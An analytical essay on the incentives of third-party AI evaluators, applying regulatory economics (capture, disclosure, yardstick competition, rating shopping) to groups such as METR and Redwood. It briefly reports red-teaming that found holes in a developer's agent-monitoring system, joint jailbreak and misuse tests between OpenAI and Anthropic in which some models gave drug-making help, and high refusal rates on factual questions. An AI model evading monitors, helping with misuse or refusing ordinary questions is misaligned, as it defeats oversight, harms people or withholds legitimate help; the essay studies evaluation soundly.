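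The charge that evaluators are too kind to developers is different from the charge that they are alarmist, and some evidence for one counts against the other. METR's conclusion that Anthropic's risks were low might suggest subservience, but it's the opposite of what an alarmist would write. Its finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace could be seen as brave or as free advertising. Evidence can test a charge of bias if critics say in advance which findings would show it, but not if they treat every finding as confirmation.

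METR's best-known measurement, the "time horizon", offers a partial test. It expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark's design isn't good enough for its influence. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis, which had treated the human times as exact and ignored people's failed attempts.

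The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less reliable. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. On this point, METR's simpler method had made AI look less capable, which is not what one would expect if METR were trying to frighten the public. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

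An evaluator's outlook may influence what it chooses to study. METR, for example, says it studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Specialising isn't improper, and stating the aim makes it easier to allow for. But if the organisations with the best access all had the same speciality, other harms would get less attention. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public.

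To address this, the AI Evaluator Forum's letter says that developers should embed several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and let them report where they disagree. The signatories include Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against bias in AI, and researchers who worry mainly about catastrophe. Transluce's work on mental health shows that evaluators already study more immediate harms. Developers decide whether a wider range of organisations gets deep access, because they choose whom to invite.

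A shared fear of catastrophe could also make an evaluator more lenient. Evaluators who think a company takes the danger seriously may give it the benefit of the doubt, much as Kwak thinks bank supervisors did with bankers they admired. Campaigners for stricter laws argue that the whole practice of testing models for dangerous abilities gives companies a similar benefit of the doubt, because it lets development continue until somebody proves a model dangerous, when companies ought to prove their models safe first. Defenders of evaluation reply that evaluators didn't choose this burden of proof and can't reverse it, and that a law requiring proof of safety would need the tests they are developing. The reply is convincing about the value of the tests, but an evaluator could still say publicly that a low measured risk doesn't settle whether a company should build the next model.

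## When developers may refuse: how voluntary access changes the incentives

The firm in Laffont and Tirole's model may turn down a contract but can't stop the overseer from investigating, whereas an AI developer can usually refuse evaluators access. Bommasani and colleagues value third-party evaluators partly for having no commercial or contractual ties to developers, but note that these evaluators still need developers' permission to assess models.

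Developers have kept evaluators out before without obvious harm to themselves. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post on AI Lab Watch, a site that rated developers' safety practices, METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. The post reported only one recent case of a developer letting an outside evaluator test a model before release. Google DeepMind had apparently shared two models with the British government's testers, but it left the safety training in place and didn't let them retrain the models.

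An evaluator's main asset in negotiating with developers is its credibility. A developer can test its own models, perhaps better than outsiders can, but sceptics have little reason to believe the results. An evaluator can reassure those sceptics only as long as they think it would have published a bad result.

### When candour pays

A simple model shows how valuable a reputation has to be to keep an evaluator honest. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An evaluator finds something that would embarrass a developer, and can publish it or keep quiet. If it publishes, the developer may never let it in again. If it keeps quiet, somebody may find out, and the evaluator then loses its reputation. Publishing pays if

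d × R ≥ x × δA / (1 − δ)

where A is what a year of access is worth to the evaluator, x is the chance that the developer excludes it for publishing, d is the chance that somebody discovers the suppression, and R is what the reputation is worth. The discount factor δ is the value today of receiving 1 next year.

Suppose access is worth 1 a year and δ is 0.9. All access from next year onwards is then worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, or 9 in total. If candour carries a 30% chance of exclusion, the evaluator's expected loss from it is 2.7. If others detect suppression 20% of the time, the evaluator's reputation must be worth at least 13.5, or 1.5 times the value of all its future access, for the risk of detection to offset that loss.

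This is less demanding than it sounds, because a scandal would probably end the access too, since developers gain little from inviting an evaluator that nobody believes. The 13.5 would then include the 9, and the evaluator's standing with donors, readers and recruits would have to be worth only the other 4.5.

| Assumption changed | Expected cost of candour | Reputation must be worth |
|---|---|---|
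| None | 2.7 | 13.5 |
| The chance of exclusion is 10% | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Others detect suppression 60% of the time | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Others detect suppression 5% of the time | 2.7 | 54 |
| Access is worth 0.25 a year | 0.7 | 3.4 |

The low detection rate may be the most realistic one for findings that an evaluator softens rather than hides, because outsiders rarely see the first draft. Later events will rarely expose a softened report either. If an evaluator reports a 1% chance that a model will cause a disaster next year, when its evidence pointed to 5%, and the 5% estimate is right, there is still a 95% chance that no disaster happens and the report looks sound.

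An evaluator that has always been discreet has more to lose by speaking up than one that is regularly candid. The figure of 2.7 assumes that a discreet evaluator would keep its access permanently. An evaluator that expects to publish something embarrassing every year, with a 30% risk of exclusion each time, would probably lose its access within a few years anyway. Its future access is therefore worth only about 2.4, so its expected loss from candour is about 0.7 and its reputation need be worth only 3.6.

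Outsiders can't measure the chance that a developer will exclude an evaluator, but they have some evidence. METR rejected the reasoning in one of Anthropic's risk reports in May 2026, and by October Anthropic had given it deeper access. So evaluators don't always lose access when they criticize a developer, though METR's agreement that the risk was low may have helped.

An organisation with enough other work can use access to developers without depending on it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Redwood still gets some access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices with METR investigating the break-in at Hugging Face.

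### What happened to the rating agencies

Credit rating agencies also sell their credibility. After the financial crisis, critics accused them of being deliberately lax in rating complex securities, including those backed by risky subprime mortgages. The agencies replied that they would never have risked their reputations that way.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested this defence in a formal model and found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When those ratings become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings every time.

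That last result is surprising because a better reputation always favours honesty in the candour model, which leaves out what the firm gains. A favourable report is worth more to the firm when it comes from a trusted source, so a good reputation can increase the reward for laxity as well as the loss from getting caught.

As evidence, Mathis and colleagues point out that the three main agencies gave their top rating, AAA, to a growing share of subprime mortgage securities over eight years, other things being equal. This fits the model, but the rise could also have happened because the agencies believed their own mistaken forecasts.

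METR takes no fees from developers, so its closest equivalent to a rating agency's income from complex products is the share of its work that needs a developer's permission. Anyone can test a released model or study how to design better tests, but reporting on unreleased models and internal records requires consent. This reporting is also the most useful work an evaluator does. An evaluator that did almost nothing else would be in much the same position as a rating agency that relied on mortgage securities for its income, even if the evaluator were never paid.

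A developer's incentives also depend on how critically its audience reads an assessment. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) found that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when more investors take them at face value. If customers and journalists treat any outside assessment as a sign of safety, a developer can benefit from a weak one.

The risk of losing a large reputation has not always kept auditors honest. A reader replying to Shlegeris brought up Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. In the reader's account, the firm kept quiet because Enron was too big a client to lose, and the fraud eventually brought down both companies. If that is right, the auditors may have thought they were unlikely to be caught, or the people handling the account may have cared more about keeping it than about the firm's reputation.

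### Why a developer would agree

A firm that is free to refuse an arrangement must expect to do at least as well by accepting it. Economists call this condition the participation constraint. For a developer considering an outside assessment, it can be written as

V + N ≥ K + L

where V is what a credible assessment is worth to the developer, N is the harm it would suffer by refusing, K is the cost of hosting the evaluator and L is the expected damage from bad findings.

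Suppose V is 6, K is 2, L is 5, and refusing does the developer no harm, so N is 0. The developer refuses, because V is less than K + L, which is 7. The evaluator could offer it a veto over publication, which might reduce L to 2. If readers don't notice the veto, the developer now accepts, because K + L has fallen to 4. If readers notice and trust the report less, V might fall to 3, and the developer would refuse again. Evaluators therefore have a reason to make concessions before they have found anything, and attentive readers make those concessions less useful to developers. Outsiders could also help the evaluator get access on the original terms by thinking worse of developers that refuse. If this raised N to 1, the developer would no longer have a reason to refuse.

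Developers have real reasons not to host an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues mention the staff time involved, the risk that evaluators in the office will see trade secrets unrelated to their work, and the fear that they will find something with legal consequences. Developers can reduce these problems by supervising evaluators, limiting what they take away, and making them wait before they join a competitor. In 2024 AI Lab Watch quoted Anthropic's statement that working with METR had required "significant science and engineering support", but couldn't see why simply letting an evaluator send questions to a model should be difficult.

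Developers also benefit directly from giving evaluators access. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. A developer would want to know about such vulnerabilities even if they were never made public.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the firms' own account of why they invite outsiders. The Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading developers. It describes three uses:

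- **Confirmation.** The assessor checks the developer's own work, for example by rerunning a test in which a model came out just below a danger threshold.
- **Robustness.** The assessor applies different methods, or attacks the model's safeguards as a criminal might.
- **Supplementation.** The assessor provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks, such as biologists who can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

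The Forum argues that confirmation can build outsiders' confidence in a developer's claims. This is the benefit that depends most on the assessor's credibility. A developer can benefit from supplementation even if no report is published, so it is the easiest kind of access to grant, and the public may learn the least from it.

In the Forum's account, developers also keep control of the arrangement. They use outside assessors "where appropriate", decide when to involve them and how much access to give them, and provide "only the minimum information necessary". Some of these limits are sensible, because a careless assessor could leak a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But an assessor who receives only what the developer considers necessary can't easily discover that other information was relevant. The Forum even allows the developer's own employees to carry out some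 robustness assessments if they are independent enough of the teams that did the original work, which could improve the tests but would do little to convince a sceptic.

The Forum wrote this before the pledges of September 2026, and some of its members have since gone further. It also acknowledged that few organisations could do the work and that nobody had settled how to fund them.

### Pressure from customers, insurers and lawmakers

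A developer may also agree to an assessment because other people want one. A hospital choosing an AI system may want an outside opinion. Investors and insurers would like to know how likely a developer is to cause an accident it has to pay for, and staff who worry about safety may prefer to work somewhere that lets outsiders check. Most of these people could be satisfied with a private report, though, so the public could still learn little even if their pressure led to more access.

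Firms in other industries have had similar motives. Innes and Sam (2008) list reasons companies cut pollution voluntarily, including avoiding liability, preventing boycotts, and getting fewer inspections. Companies may also hope to discourage campaigns for stricter rules or encourage rules that would cost their competitors more.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how an industry can forestall a law by regulating itself. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost 4. The public would gain a net 6, so it campaigns. But if the industry voluntarily provides 7 of the 10, a law would add only 3, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so the public doesn't campaign. The industry avoids the rest of the law's requirements, and the public is slightly better off, with 7 instead of 6.

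Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies released less toxic waste when the threat of regulation, which they measured by membership in conservation groups, grew. This supports the theory, although those members may also have pressured companies directly, as customers or neighbours.

The good result in the example depends on the public knowing how much voluntary access is worth. If it is worth only 2 but people think it is worth 7, they won't campaign, and they end up with 2 instead of 6. An evaluator that overstated how much it could see would therefore help the industry avoid regulation, even if every finding it published was accurate. The industry could also give less access once public attention had moved on.

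It isn't clear how far this motive explains developers' behaviour. They gave much more access in 2026, when the threat of regulation was growing, but their models were also causing more serious incidents, so they had more reason to want help. Voluntary access hasn't prevented legislation. According to Charnock and colleagues, an Illinois law of 2026 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with it.

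### What outsiders can learn from silence

In theory, the public could learn a lot from a refusal. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of apples, in boxes that hold up to 100, who may say nothing but may not lie. If a box has no label, buyers should assume that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said so. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers should assume that there are exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague and so states the true number.

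Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman trying to persuade a buyer, and suggested that the same model could describe a regulated firm and its regulator. In that model, the firm reveals everything if communication costs nothing and the regulator can tell when the firm is withholding information.

Suppose the quality of developers' safety work is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an assessment would reveal it. If only developers above 80 invited an evaluator, outsiders would rate the others at their average, 40. Developers between 40 and 80 would do better by inviting an evaluator too. That would lower the average of the rest to 20, and the process would continue until only the very worst developers had anything to gain from not inviting one.

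Most real markets don't work this way. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of teaching slides from Stanford, explains how a cost of disclosure stops the process. Let c be the cost, and T the quality at which a developer doesn't mind whether it discloses. If it discloses, it is left with T − c. If it stays silent, outsiders rate it at the average of everyone below T, which is T/2. So

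T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c

If disclosure costs 10, developers who score below 20 for carefulness stay silent, and outsiders rate them at 10. If it costs 30, everyone below 60 stays silent, and outsiders can't tell a fairly careful developer at 59 from one at 0. If it costs 50 or more, nobody discloses.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) set out to explain why managers also keep quiet about things that would cost their companies nothing to reveal. In Smith's version of the answer, outsiders may not know whether the manager has any information. Suppose half of developers have never run a particular safety test and can't prove that they haven't. Outsiders then can't assume the worst about a developer that reports no result. A developer that has run the test can do better by hiding any score below about 41 than by publishing it. If only one developer in ten had not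 run the test, that threshold would fall to about 24.

In AI, outsiders often don't know which tests a developer has run, and developers say that publishing some results would help their competitors. Disclosure may even do the most harm to the developers that have made the most progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that has found a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. The warning helps people protect themselves, but it also suggests to a competitor that the developer is ahead.

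To illustrate Ding's model, suppose warning the public is worth 7 to a developer. A competitor responds to half of all warnings by speeding up its own research, which reduces the payoff by 6 for an advanced developer and by 2 for a less advanced one. Before subtracting the cost of preparing the evidence, the advanced developer therefore expects to gain 4 from a warning and the less advanced one expects to gain 6. If that cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, the advanced developer warns the public 20% of the time and the less advanced one 30%. An advanced developer's silence may therefore show only that it has a lead to protect. This is a theoretical result, and Ding doesn't claim to show that any particular company has kept quiet for this reason.

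People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which some people knew a score and could reveal or hide it, while others had to guess it. People who knew the score tended to reveal it when it was good and hide it when it was bad. When no score was revealed, many of those guessing guessed too high, unless they got repeated feedback. An earlier version of the study found that people guessed better after seeing how often others had disclosed each score. People in a laboratory have less at stake than an insurer or a legislator, but the public gets little repeated feedback about AI to learn from.

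### Reporting refusals and redactions

An evaluator can't make a trade secret less valuable, but it can remove some of the doubt about why a developer has no published assessment. If it publishes only finished assessments, outsiders can't tell a developer that refused from one that was never invited. METR's spring pilot had this weakness because companies could leave without the public knowing. If the evaluator also names every developer it invited, outsiders can tell which ones refused. When disclosure costs 10, developers below 20 will still refuse.

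The same applies to gaps within a report. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to say whether a redaction matters to their conclusions, and developers to give the evaluator a specific reason whenever they deny a request. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that outside reviewers with no conflicts of interest say publicly whether a company removed key evidence and whether doing so was reasonable. Readers then have less reason to assume the worst about a redaction if a reviewer who has read the missing passage considers it reasonable, and can be more suspicious if the reviewer considers it unjustified, since protecting a secret was probably not the reason for it.

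Evaluators still have to decide how harshly to judge what they can't see, and Shlegeris describes a problem with either choice. If an evaluator gives secretive developers its best guess, those with the worst records gain by staying secretive. If it marks them down for secrecy, its scores stop being accurate estimates, and developers can tell their own staff that the evaluator doesn't know what it is talking about. AI Lab Watch initially gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible.

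An evaluator could avoid part of this problem by publishing separate judgements of how safe it thinks the developer is and how much the developer let it see. Readers could then decide how much to hold the secrecy against the developer. But threatening to publicise refusals won't always improve access, because a developer that expects close attention to every redaction may refuse all access. The threat works best when enough people would hold a refusal against the developer.

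### Public evidence or trusted verdicts

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should rely on their reputations as little as possible. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks talk of "verifying" developers' safety claims is premature. Nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about this are too vague to prove or disprove. Evaluators should therefore produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but not their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

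Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn how their competitors handle safety problems in enough detail to copy what works, which is hard to do through private channels. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could take part in setting standards. And other experts could judge the evaluators, so a developer could less easily get away with choosing a friendly one.

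The last benefit is the most relevant to the candour model. An evaluator that publishes only a verdict can soften it with little risk, but if it also publishes the evidence, other experts can see when the verdict doesn't follow. If this raised the chance of detection from 5% to 20%, the reputation needed to keep the evaluator honest would fall from 54 to 13.5. Publishing evidence is less useful for revealing what an evaluator left out or which questions it chose not to ask.

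The first benefit is harder to reconcile with the participation constraint. Cotra wants competitors to learn from each other's safety work, while Anthropic says it removed evidence from METR's November assessment so that competitors would not learn how to speed up their own research. These aims are compatible when the evidence concerns only safety, such as how often a monitoring system misses a dangerous action, but they conflict when it would also help a competitor build more capable models. A developer asked to publish evidence of that kind may refuse access.

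Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time will always leave gaps. METR's Hugging Face report included a methods appendix, but not METR's code or its instructions to the AI systems it used for the analysis. Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as the investigators could.

Shlegeris draws a similar distinction between reporting a fact that readers can't check and reporting only that "based on private facts, things look ok". Readers who get only the verdict have to trust the evaluator's reasoning as well as its honesty, and in a field with no agreed methods that reasoning could easily be wrong. Cotra's preference for public evidence is therefore a good general rule. But legislators sometimes have to act before a company will release its data. In those cases, a verdict from someone who has seen the data is better than nothing, as long as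 the evaluator makes clear which conclusions rest on facts it can't publish.

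## How competition among developers and among evaluators changes the incentives

Most of the models discussed so far have one firm and one overseer. In practice, several developers compete for customers, and several evaluators compete for access and donations. Competition among developers can help an overseer, because it can compare them and may learn about one from another. Competition among evaluators can have the opposite effect, because a developer may be able to choose an evaluator whose verdict suits it.

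### Comparing one firm with another

An overseer that can't judge a firm's costs directly can look at what similar firms spend. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes basing the price a regulated firm receives on the costs of identical firms instead of its own.

Suppose two electricity companies serve different towns with the same technology. As in Laffont and Tirole's model, each company's cost is β − e, where e is its managers' effort, which costs them e²/80. The regulator doesn't know β. It pays each company whatever the other one spends, plus 20 for effort. A company's own spending doesn't affect its payment, so it keeps every unit it saves. It cuts costs until saving one more unit would take a full unit's worth of effort, which happens when e is 40. If β is 110, each company spends 70 and receives 90, which exactly covers its spending and its managers' effort.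 If β is 90, each spends 50 and receives 70. In both cases, the regulator pays the right amount without being told β.

Shleifer's scheme also works for firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. The abstract cites a similar real scheme in Medicare, the American health insurance programme, which pays hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis.

The scheme fails if the companies cooperate. Suppose both agree to make no effort to cut costs when β is 110. Each then spends 110, receives 130 and earns 20. A company that secretly cut its costs would earn 40 for one year, but the other would then start cutting too and neither would make a profit. The agreement lasts if the companies value a profit of 1 next year at 0.5 or more today. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) studies two identical firms in a repeated game and finds that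 collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards the firm that tells the truth. In the example, a bonus of 10 for the company that breaks the agreement would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6.

Adding firms may not solve the problem. *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (2017) finds that collusion may become easier as the number of similar firms grows, and that the effect was stronger in a laboratory experiment than the theory predicts. Differences in size should make collusion harder, but they also make the firms harder to compare. Firms may also hold back because of the "ratchet effect" described in *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, in which a firm that shows its costs are low gives the regulator a reason to impose stricter terms next time.

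An AI evaluator could judge safety work by comparing developers, for example on how often each one's monitoring system misses a dangerous action. In its spring pilot, METR received private information from four developers at once, which is a good start. But the measure would have to be the same for all of them. A developer that looks harder for incidents will find more, so a simple count of incidents would make the most careful developer look worst.

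Comparison also can't reveal a weakness that every developer shares, whether or not they colluded. If all their monitoring systems miss half of dangerous actions, a system that misses half looks normal.

### Rivals that expose each other

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the long-standing assumption among lawyers and politicians that the truth comes out when opposing sides argue. They studied parties that can supply verifiable evidence. They found that a decision-maker who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competition, because it can draw its own conclusions from what a party leaves out. Competition is generally not enough for a decision-maker who is naive or poorly informed, but it can make up for some or all of what the decision-maker lacks if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

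*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) argues that for all the information to come out, at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. If only one developer's model helps people make weapons, its competitors would like the public to know. If every developer's model does, none of them may want to raise the subject. An overseer that relied on rivals for information would hear about individual failures but miss a problem that affected the whole industry.

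Competition can even reduce what firms disclose. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy that drug only if they think it is more likely than not to work. Each company can either publish enough information for patients to tell whether its drug works for them or publish nothing. The table shows the share of all patients who buy from each company, with Company A first.

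| | Company B publishes nothing | Company B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A publishes nothing** | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| **Company A publishes** | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Both companies would sell more if both published than if neither did, because the cautious patients would start buying. But whatever Company B does, Company A sells more by publishing nothing, since a patient who learns that A's drug won't work goes to B. The same is true for B, so neither publishes, and patients learn less than they would if the two companies acted as a cartel.

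The result changes if each company can also publish information about the other's drug. Company A can then raise its share from 25% to 40% by revealing B's results. B has the same incentive, and patients can end up learning everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that, depending on what the firms want, competition can reduce information unless each firm can reveal by itself anything that all of them could reveal together. Their model assumes that evidence costs nothing to produce and that the firms act at the same time. If they take turns, each may keep quiet because it expects the others to retaliate by revealing more.

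AI developers can check one another on only some of what the public needs to know. A developer can test a competitor's released model, but it can't examine its unreleased models, training records or internal incidents. So rivalry is most likely to expose faults in products that outsiders could test anyway, and least likely to help where evaluators depend most on the developer for information.

### One firm breaks ranks

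A firm can also help an overseer by providing information about the whole industry, as S.C. Johnson did when it showed that aerosol makers could do without chlorofluorocarbons. The American road safety agency had similar luck with tyres. According to Coglianese and colleagues, it could develop a meaningful standard only after one manufacturer, Uniroyal, broke with the others and submitted its own proposal for rating tread wear, traction and resistance to blowouts.

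Coglianese and colleagues conclude that a regulator may serve the public by getting close to one firm, even if the relationship looks like capture. The firm gets some favourable treatment, and the regulator gets information that lets it write a better rule for everybody. This is a reasonable bargain if the favour is small and the information is good, but the regulator can't easily tell how good the information is. It might, for example, require a technology that the helpful firm already uses, even though a competitor has a cheaper one that works as well.

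Firms can punish another firm for sharing information with regulators. A former executive of a large retailer told Coglianese and colleagues that after it cooperated with regulators, "We took a lot of hits" from others in the industry. Some later refused to support it on other issues, and competitors occasionally tried to hold up its construction projects. Regulators can protect a source by keeping its name secret and by using a fact only after confirming it elsewhere. For this reason, Coglianese and colleagues defend some secrecy in government. But secrecy makes it harder for the public to see whether the regulator has conceded too much to its source.

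A company that reveals what its industry hides may also go unrewarded. The tobacco company Liggett released documents about the industry's efforts to hide the dangers of smoking, then asked for special treatment in the legal settlement that followed. It didn't get an exemption, largely because the other companies united against it.

This approach works best when one firm would lose much less than its competitors from a new rule. S.C. Johnson, for example, used chlorofluorocarbons in only a small fraction of its aerosols. If a fact would do similar damage to every firm, the regulator has to find insiders who will talk or compel the firms to answer. A finding that the usual way of monitoring AI agents doesn't work could be such a fact, because it would embarrass every developer that relies on the method. A developer with a better method would have a reason to speak up, but it might prefer to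 keep the method to itself.

### Secrecy and rules that burden rivals

Competition gives developers more reason to withhold information, and Anthropic cited it as the reason for its redactions in METR's November assessment. With no close competitors, a developer would lose little by explaining how it had sped up its research. Pressure to hide capability research can also lead developers to withhold safety evidence, since the same document often contains both.

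Rivalry also affects which rules firms ask for. Coglianese and colleagues point out that a regulation that raises a firm's cost per unit by ten dollars can help that firm if it raises competitors' costs by twenty, unless customers respond to higher prices by buying much less. Such a firm has a reason to give the regulator accurate information about a real danger. When the FDA was preparing rules on how companies make dietary supplements, the larger manufacturers shared information because they hoped for a "level playing field" with irresponsible firms.

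Large firms can often bear a fixed cost more easily than small ones. If a compulsory assessment costs $5 million a year, a developer with 500 million customers pays one cent per customer, while one with a million customers pays $5 per customer. Stigler would expect the larger developer to support the requirement as a barrier to new competitors. The requirement may still be justified, since a small developer's model could be as dangerous as a large one's. But an overseer that hears mainly from large developers may not learn that a cheaper test, or one that applies only to dangerous models, would protect the public equally well.

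### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results together in August. This is the best available example of what rivals will reveal about each other.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models did well at resisting users' attempts to override the operator's instructions, slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one set of tests. They were weaker than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, and when they did answer, their accuracy was low.

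Anthropic also found faults in OpenAI's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company found a model that appeared seriously misaligned. According to VentureBeat, the companies hoped the results would help businesses choose between models.

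The companies seem to have treated each other fairly. OpenAI reported results in which Claude beat OpenAI's own models, and said that Claude did about as well as o3 in one jailbreak scenario once OpenAI allowed for errors by the automatic grader. It also warned against precise comparisons. One set of hostile prompts, for instance, came from people looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which may have given Claude an advantage on that test.

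The exercise did less to reduce dependence. It covered only released models, and OpenAI tested through the same public interface as customers, though both companies relaxed some safeguards for the tests. Neither company examined the other's training, internal incidents or unreleased systems. Each also knew the other was about to publish a report on it, which gave both a reason to be polite. The results can't show whether either company held anything back.

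A rival that tests a model also depends on the developer for access. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon after the tests in a dispute over its terms of use. Both companies said the withdrawal had nothing to do with the tests. But a rival has an obvious commercial use for what it learns, so a developer has a better excuse to shut out a rival than a nonprofit.

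### Shopping for a good score

Competition among evaluators can inflate published safety scores even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model deserves a score of 60, but testing is imprecise, so an evaluator is equally likely to give it 50, 60 or 70. The average is correct. But suppose the developer has two evaluators test the model privately and publishes only the better score. Of the nine equally likely pairs of scores, the better score is 70 in five, 60 in three and 50 in one, so the published score averages 64.4.

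| Evaluators the developer tries | Average published score if scores are 50, 60 or 70 | Average published score if scores are 40, 60 or 80 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 60 |
| Two | 64.4 | 68.9 |
| Three | 66.7 | 73.3 |

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) explains inflated credit ratings as a result of issuers shopping for the highest rating. Rating agencies mostly agree about simple assets, so an issuer gains little by asking several. Their ratings differ more for complex assets, which gives issuers more reason to shop around. More competition among agencies makes the inflation worse. Testing whether an AI model would deceive its developer is probably more like rating a complex security than a simple one, because experts disagree about how to do it.

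Readers could correct for shopping if they knew how many evaluators the developer had tried. In the example, they would subtract 4.4 from the better of two scores. But a developer that hides a bad score has no reason to mention the test.

Agencies may also respond by becoming less honest. In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's 2012 model of credit ratings, an issuer can choose to buy only the most favourable rating, and an agency may understate risk to win the issuer's business. They find that competition can make the market less efficient because it makes it easier for issuers to shop for ratings.

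Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied what happened when Fitch gained a substantial share of the market for rating American companies' bonds, which Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated. As competition from Fitch grew, the two older agencies' ratings went up. Those ratings also became less closely related to the interest investors demanded and worse at predicting which companies would default.

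This evidence casts doubt on the idea that more evaluators must mean better evaluations. It isn't conclusive, because Fitch wasn't assigned to industries at random and may have grown fastest where something else was already making ratings higher or less accurate. The pattern also doesn't establish that issuers were shopping for higher ratings. Competition might instead have reduced the future profits an agency would lose by damaging its reputation, which would give it less reason to be honest.

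The candour model from the previous section suggests that a second AI evaluator helps if it checks the first one's work, but does harm if it only gives the developer an alternative. If a developer can easily replace its evaluator, the chance of exclusion might double from 30% to 60%, which would raise the reputation needed to keep the evaluator honest from 13.5 to 27. But if the second evaluator examines the same evidence and publishes its own report, the chance that somebody detects a suppressed finding might rise from 20% to 60%. The reputation needed would then fall to 9, even with the chance of exclusion at 60%.

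### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

A developer can shop for a score without changing evaluators if one evaluator allows it several attempts. Chatbot Arena, a popular website, ranks models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which documented that Meta privately tested 27 model variants there before releasing Llama 4. The study's simulations suggest that testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points.

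Dave and colleagues approximate the expected best score from N trials as

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

where μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The formula exaggerates the effect when N is small. For two trials with normally distributed scores, it gives a gain of 1.18σ, when the correct figure is 0.56σ. But it does show that the gain depends on how noisy the scores are, and that each extra trial adds less than the one before.

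Testing many variants is legitimate in itself, because some are better than others and a developer should want to release the best. The chosen variant's score is misleading to the extent that it reflects luck, and the developer can fix this by testing that variant again and publishing the new result. Until it does, smaller developers that can afford only one or two variants are at a disadvantage.

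Some evaluators also sell training data to the developers whose models they test. ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* gives the example of Scale AI, which ranks its own customers' models. Scale AI might be tempted to design tests that suit those customers. The post argues that its rankings could favour them even if everybody acted in good faith, because the people who judge the answers may share the tastes of those who wrote the training data.

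The post illustrates this with an experiment involving two imaginary data companies. GPT-4o played the experts at one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the experts at the other. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the experimenters trained a separate model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged both trained models' answers to 805 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 51% of the time, compared with 61% for Claude.

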